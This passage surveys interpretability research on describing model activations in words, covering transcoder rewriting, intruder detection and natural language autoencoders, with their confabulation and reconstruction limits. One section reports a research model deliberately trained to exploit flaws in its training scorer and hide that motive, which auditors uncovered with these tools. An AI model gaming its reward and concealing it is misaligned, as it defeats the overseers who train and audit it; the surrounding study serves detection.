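The result was more encouraging on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where the binary transcoder kept its advantage after weighting. It scored 0.80 on fuzzing against 0.66 for the ordinary transcoder, though its lead in detection shrank to 0.70 against 0.67. Quirke and colleagues trained only one transcoder of each type for this comparison, and they do not recommend binary latents for most purposes. They also do not report testing a simulator in place of the encoder.

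The researchers also tested whether latents with poor explanations matter less to the model. They sorted one binary transcoder's latents by fuzzing score into groups with about the same total number of activations, then set one group at a time to zero. Two groups with very high scores affected the loss more than the rest. Among the other groups, the effect was nearly the same whatever the score, so a rewrite could not just leave out the latents that are hard to explain.

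## Can words describe a model's internal state in some other way?

Each explanation in the rewriting experiment was a single sentence, fixed before the simulator received the text it had to make predictions about. In later work, Paulo and Belrose tested whether people can recognise a latent from examples without an explanation, and researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write a new description for every activation.

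### Recognising a latent from examples

Six months after the rewriting experiment, Paulo and Belrose (2025) called its results "mostly negative" in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* and questioned an assumption behind it. The usual scoring methods treat a latent as interpretable only if its meaning fits into a short phrase. Paulo and Belrose would also call a latent interpretable if a person grasps its meaning intuitively, well enough to tell the texts that activate it from those that don't. For example, many people can pick out sarcastic remarks without being able to define sarcasm.

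In their test, intruder detection, the reader sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at about the same strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates another latent but not this one. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the first four and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the top of the latent's activation range. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as they did (a Spearman correlation of 0.85), so a language model can replace human readers for comparing latents.

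Examples alone are therefore often enough to convey what activates a latent. But human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, which do depend on written explanations, so the latents that people recognise from examples tend to be the ones that a sentence describes well. The success of examples thus doesn't show that the sentences were the obstacle to rewriting.

Finding an intruder is also much easier than doing what an encoder does. The reader knows that exactly one passage doesn't belong and can compare it with the others, and the intruder doesn't have to resemble the genuine examples. A simulator that received example passages instead of explanations would still have to reject 32,736 latents at every token. It would probably also have to be a bigger model, because Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the simulator in the rewriting experiment, found the intruder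 only 27% of the time.

Examples seem to convey little about how strongly a latent is active. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the latent, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among four very strong examples 51% of the time. When the four examples were weak, it essentially never beat chance, and it found a strong intruder about 13% of the time.

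### Turning an activation into text and back

The second approach trains language models to encode activations as text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into an explanation and a reconstructor that turns the explanation back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study.

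The researchers run the model as usual on the earlier example, "The shop refunded her deposit", and record the residual stream at "refunded", in a layer about two thirds of the way up. They scale this vector to length 1 and call it h. The verbalizer's prompt is a request to describe a vector, and it contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's embedding with h multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates a few short paragraphs.

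The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, with one added step, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h. Training minimises the squared distance between the estimate and the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

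FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and describes what a language model would attend to at each point to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

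Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write explanations of an activation, with more reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new explanations, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

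The loss doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as one would expect if the details matter.

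Many of those details are false. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation for Claude Opus 4.6 correctly includes an upcoming rhyme on "rabbit", but it also quotes a phrase about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about specifics, and that claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens, and they advise reading explanations for themes.

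Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations. In an example from one of the NLAs the researchers retrained, the text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation called him Kristopher Ellis. Still, a language model given only a released NLA's explanation and ten possible continuations of the text chose the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

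### Describing a computation that has already run

NLAs and the 2025 experiment do different jobs, so an FVE of 0.7 does not show that NLAs succeeded where the experiment failed. An NLA's verbalizer describes h, which the original network must first compute by running every layer up to that point. EleutherAI's simulator did part of the network's computation itself, using only the text and its fixed explanations.

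An NLA also doesn't produce a fixed set of descriptions that someone could read through once. Its explanation of "refunded" applies to one occurrence of the word in one sentence, whereas the transcoder's 32,768 sentences were meant to apply to any text.

FVE also isn't comparable with the loss in the rewriting experiment, because it measures how far apart two vectors are but not how the later layers use them. An error in a direction that those layers rely on can ruin the next prediction, while a larger error elsewhere may have no effect. The baselines also differ, since an FVE of 0 corresponds to the mean activation, while the rewriting experiment compared its results with a vector of zeros. In its Gemma 2 9B project, EleutherAI put SAE reconstructions back into the eleventh layer and measured the effect on the model's predictions, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judge their reconstructions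 by FVE.

The equivalent test for an NLA would replace h with R(V(h)) in the running model and measure the rise in loss. A small rise would mean that a few paragraphs can hold nearly everything the later layers need from that position, but not that words could replace the earlier layers.

### What a good reconstruction proves

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an explanation that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and also interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor. In that case, one could delete the interpretation, or replace it with a false account of the state's purpose, without changing the score. If the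 interpretation does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score if it moves the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether the claims in an explanation are true. When they deleted individual claims, losing a true one hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. They add that deleting a false but related claim did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if closeness to the topic improves reconstruction.

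Attempts to reconstruct activations from quotations support their argument. In one small forum experiment, the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing anything. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA. Its quotations were mostly invented, but usually had roughly the right subject or tone and ended on the right token. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) removed the verbalizer and gave a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B only the last 12 tokens of the real text. It reached an FVE of 0.64.

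The reconstructor's design makes these results less surprising. It starts as a copy of the layers that produced h, so when it receives the original text, or something like it, it can partly recompute the activation. A high FVE may therefore come as much from the reconstructor's own processing as from anything the explanation reveals about the model's.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how finely the explanations discriminate, using a released NLA's reconstructor to judge which of two explanations fitted an activation better. The NLA's own explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against a copy of itself with one claim changed to something false. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so that result could be luck. Detection scores have the same weakness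 as the first test, because random passages are also easy to rule out.

More training on the same objective may not help. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this down to east or west is informative, but the average of those two directions is still zero, so the best guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for the added information.

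Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has it remove the noise. An explanation that rules out north and south now helps, because the noisy copy often shows whether east or west is right. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded the verbalizer directly for accuracy. A second language model checked the explanations against the text and its likely continuations, and true claims raised the verbalizer's reward while false ones lowered it. A short final phase of this training made the claims substantially more accurate, but when the researchers used it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

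### Steering and auditing with explanations

The best evidence that the explanations describe something the model uses comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation from the carrot couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and so on. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results and added it to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line. The model then finished the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

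In a second experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward, and the resulting vector made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. Unlike the rhyme edit, this edit did not mention the intended answer, so the result is harder to explain as the model repeating a word from the edited text.

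Šekrst and Geld accept that the reconstructor produces a different vector from the edited words and that this vector affects behaviour. They deny that this confirms the description, because the model could respond to the edit in the same way whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. This seems right, but the explanations still have more content than a label, since editing their meaning changed the behaviour in the direction one would predict. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest using such edits to test individual claims.

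Steering is also a less demanding test than substitution. It adds the difference between two reconstructions to the original activation, which keeps whatever the explanation left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation at the end of the line with the reconstruction from the edited explanation. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning of the rhyme. The replacement covered one position in one prompt, so the result is only weak evidence of how well reconstructions would work in general.

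NLAs have also helped reveal what a model is hiding. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when auditors had no access to the training data, they succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools.

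The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had learned about these flaws from invented documents in its training data. The NLA's own training data did not include those documents, but its starting weights already contained some of that knowledge, so some of what it wrote may have come from the weights and not from the activation. This possibility hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the NLA's text weaker evidence of what the model was computing at a particular token.

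Bazzani and Mossing found a similar benefit with Qwen3-8B. They asked it to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. Under almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly. But Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study of a task closer to what a rewrite requires, predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In that study, NLAs gave no help beyond what the transcript already offered.

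### Describing a change instead of a state

A natural language transcoder is meant to describe what a series of layers does. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained one on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 blocks. The verbalizer receives the difference between the residual stream before the first block and after the last, and writes two or three short points about what the model made more or less likely. The reconstructor has to recover the difference from those points.

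For the warm start, Hao showed another language model the text and the tokens whose scores had risen or fallen most between the two ends of the network. FVE was 0.12 after this stage and 0.50 after reinforcement learning. Hao also compared the predictions from the reconstructed difference with the model's own, which brings the experiment closer to EleutherAI's loss test. The two agreed on the most likely next token in 11.9% of cases after the warm start and 29.5% after reinforcement learning.

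For 100 explanations, Hao then checked whether the expected continuation was plausible and whether the tokens described as more or less likely really were. Twenty passed both checks and 24 failed both. The explanations were best where few continuations made sense, as with "inch" after a number in a list of pizza sizes. They often correctly described the continuation as a date or a name but gave the wrong one.

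Recovering half the variance and under a third of the top predictions is a modest result, though Qwen2.5-0.5B is a very small model and also had to serve as verbalizer and reconstructor. The choice of layers also makes this a weaker test of computation than it sounds. The difference across the whole network is the final state minus the current token's embedding, so describing it is much like describing the final state.

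The verbalizer also depends on the original network, because Qwen has to run all 24 blocks before the verbalizer has a difference to describe. To replace those blocks, the verbalizer would have to write its explanation from their input alone. At a single position, that input is only the current token's embedding, which contains nothing about the preceding text. A single MLP would be a better place to start, since its output depends only on its input at the same position. But the verbalizer might still compute the MLP's output itself and use the explanation only to pass it on.
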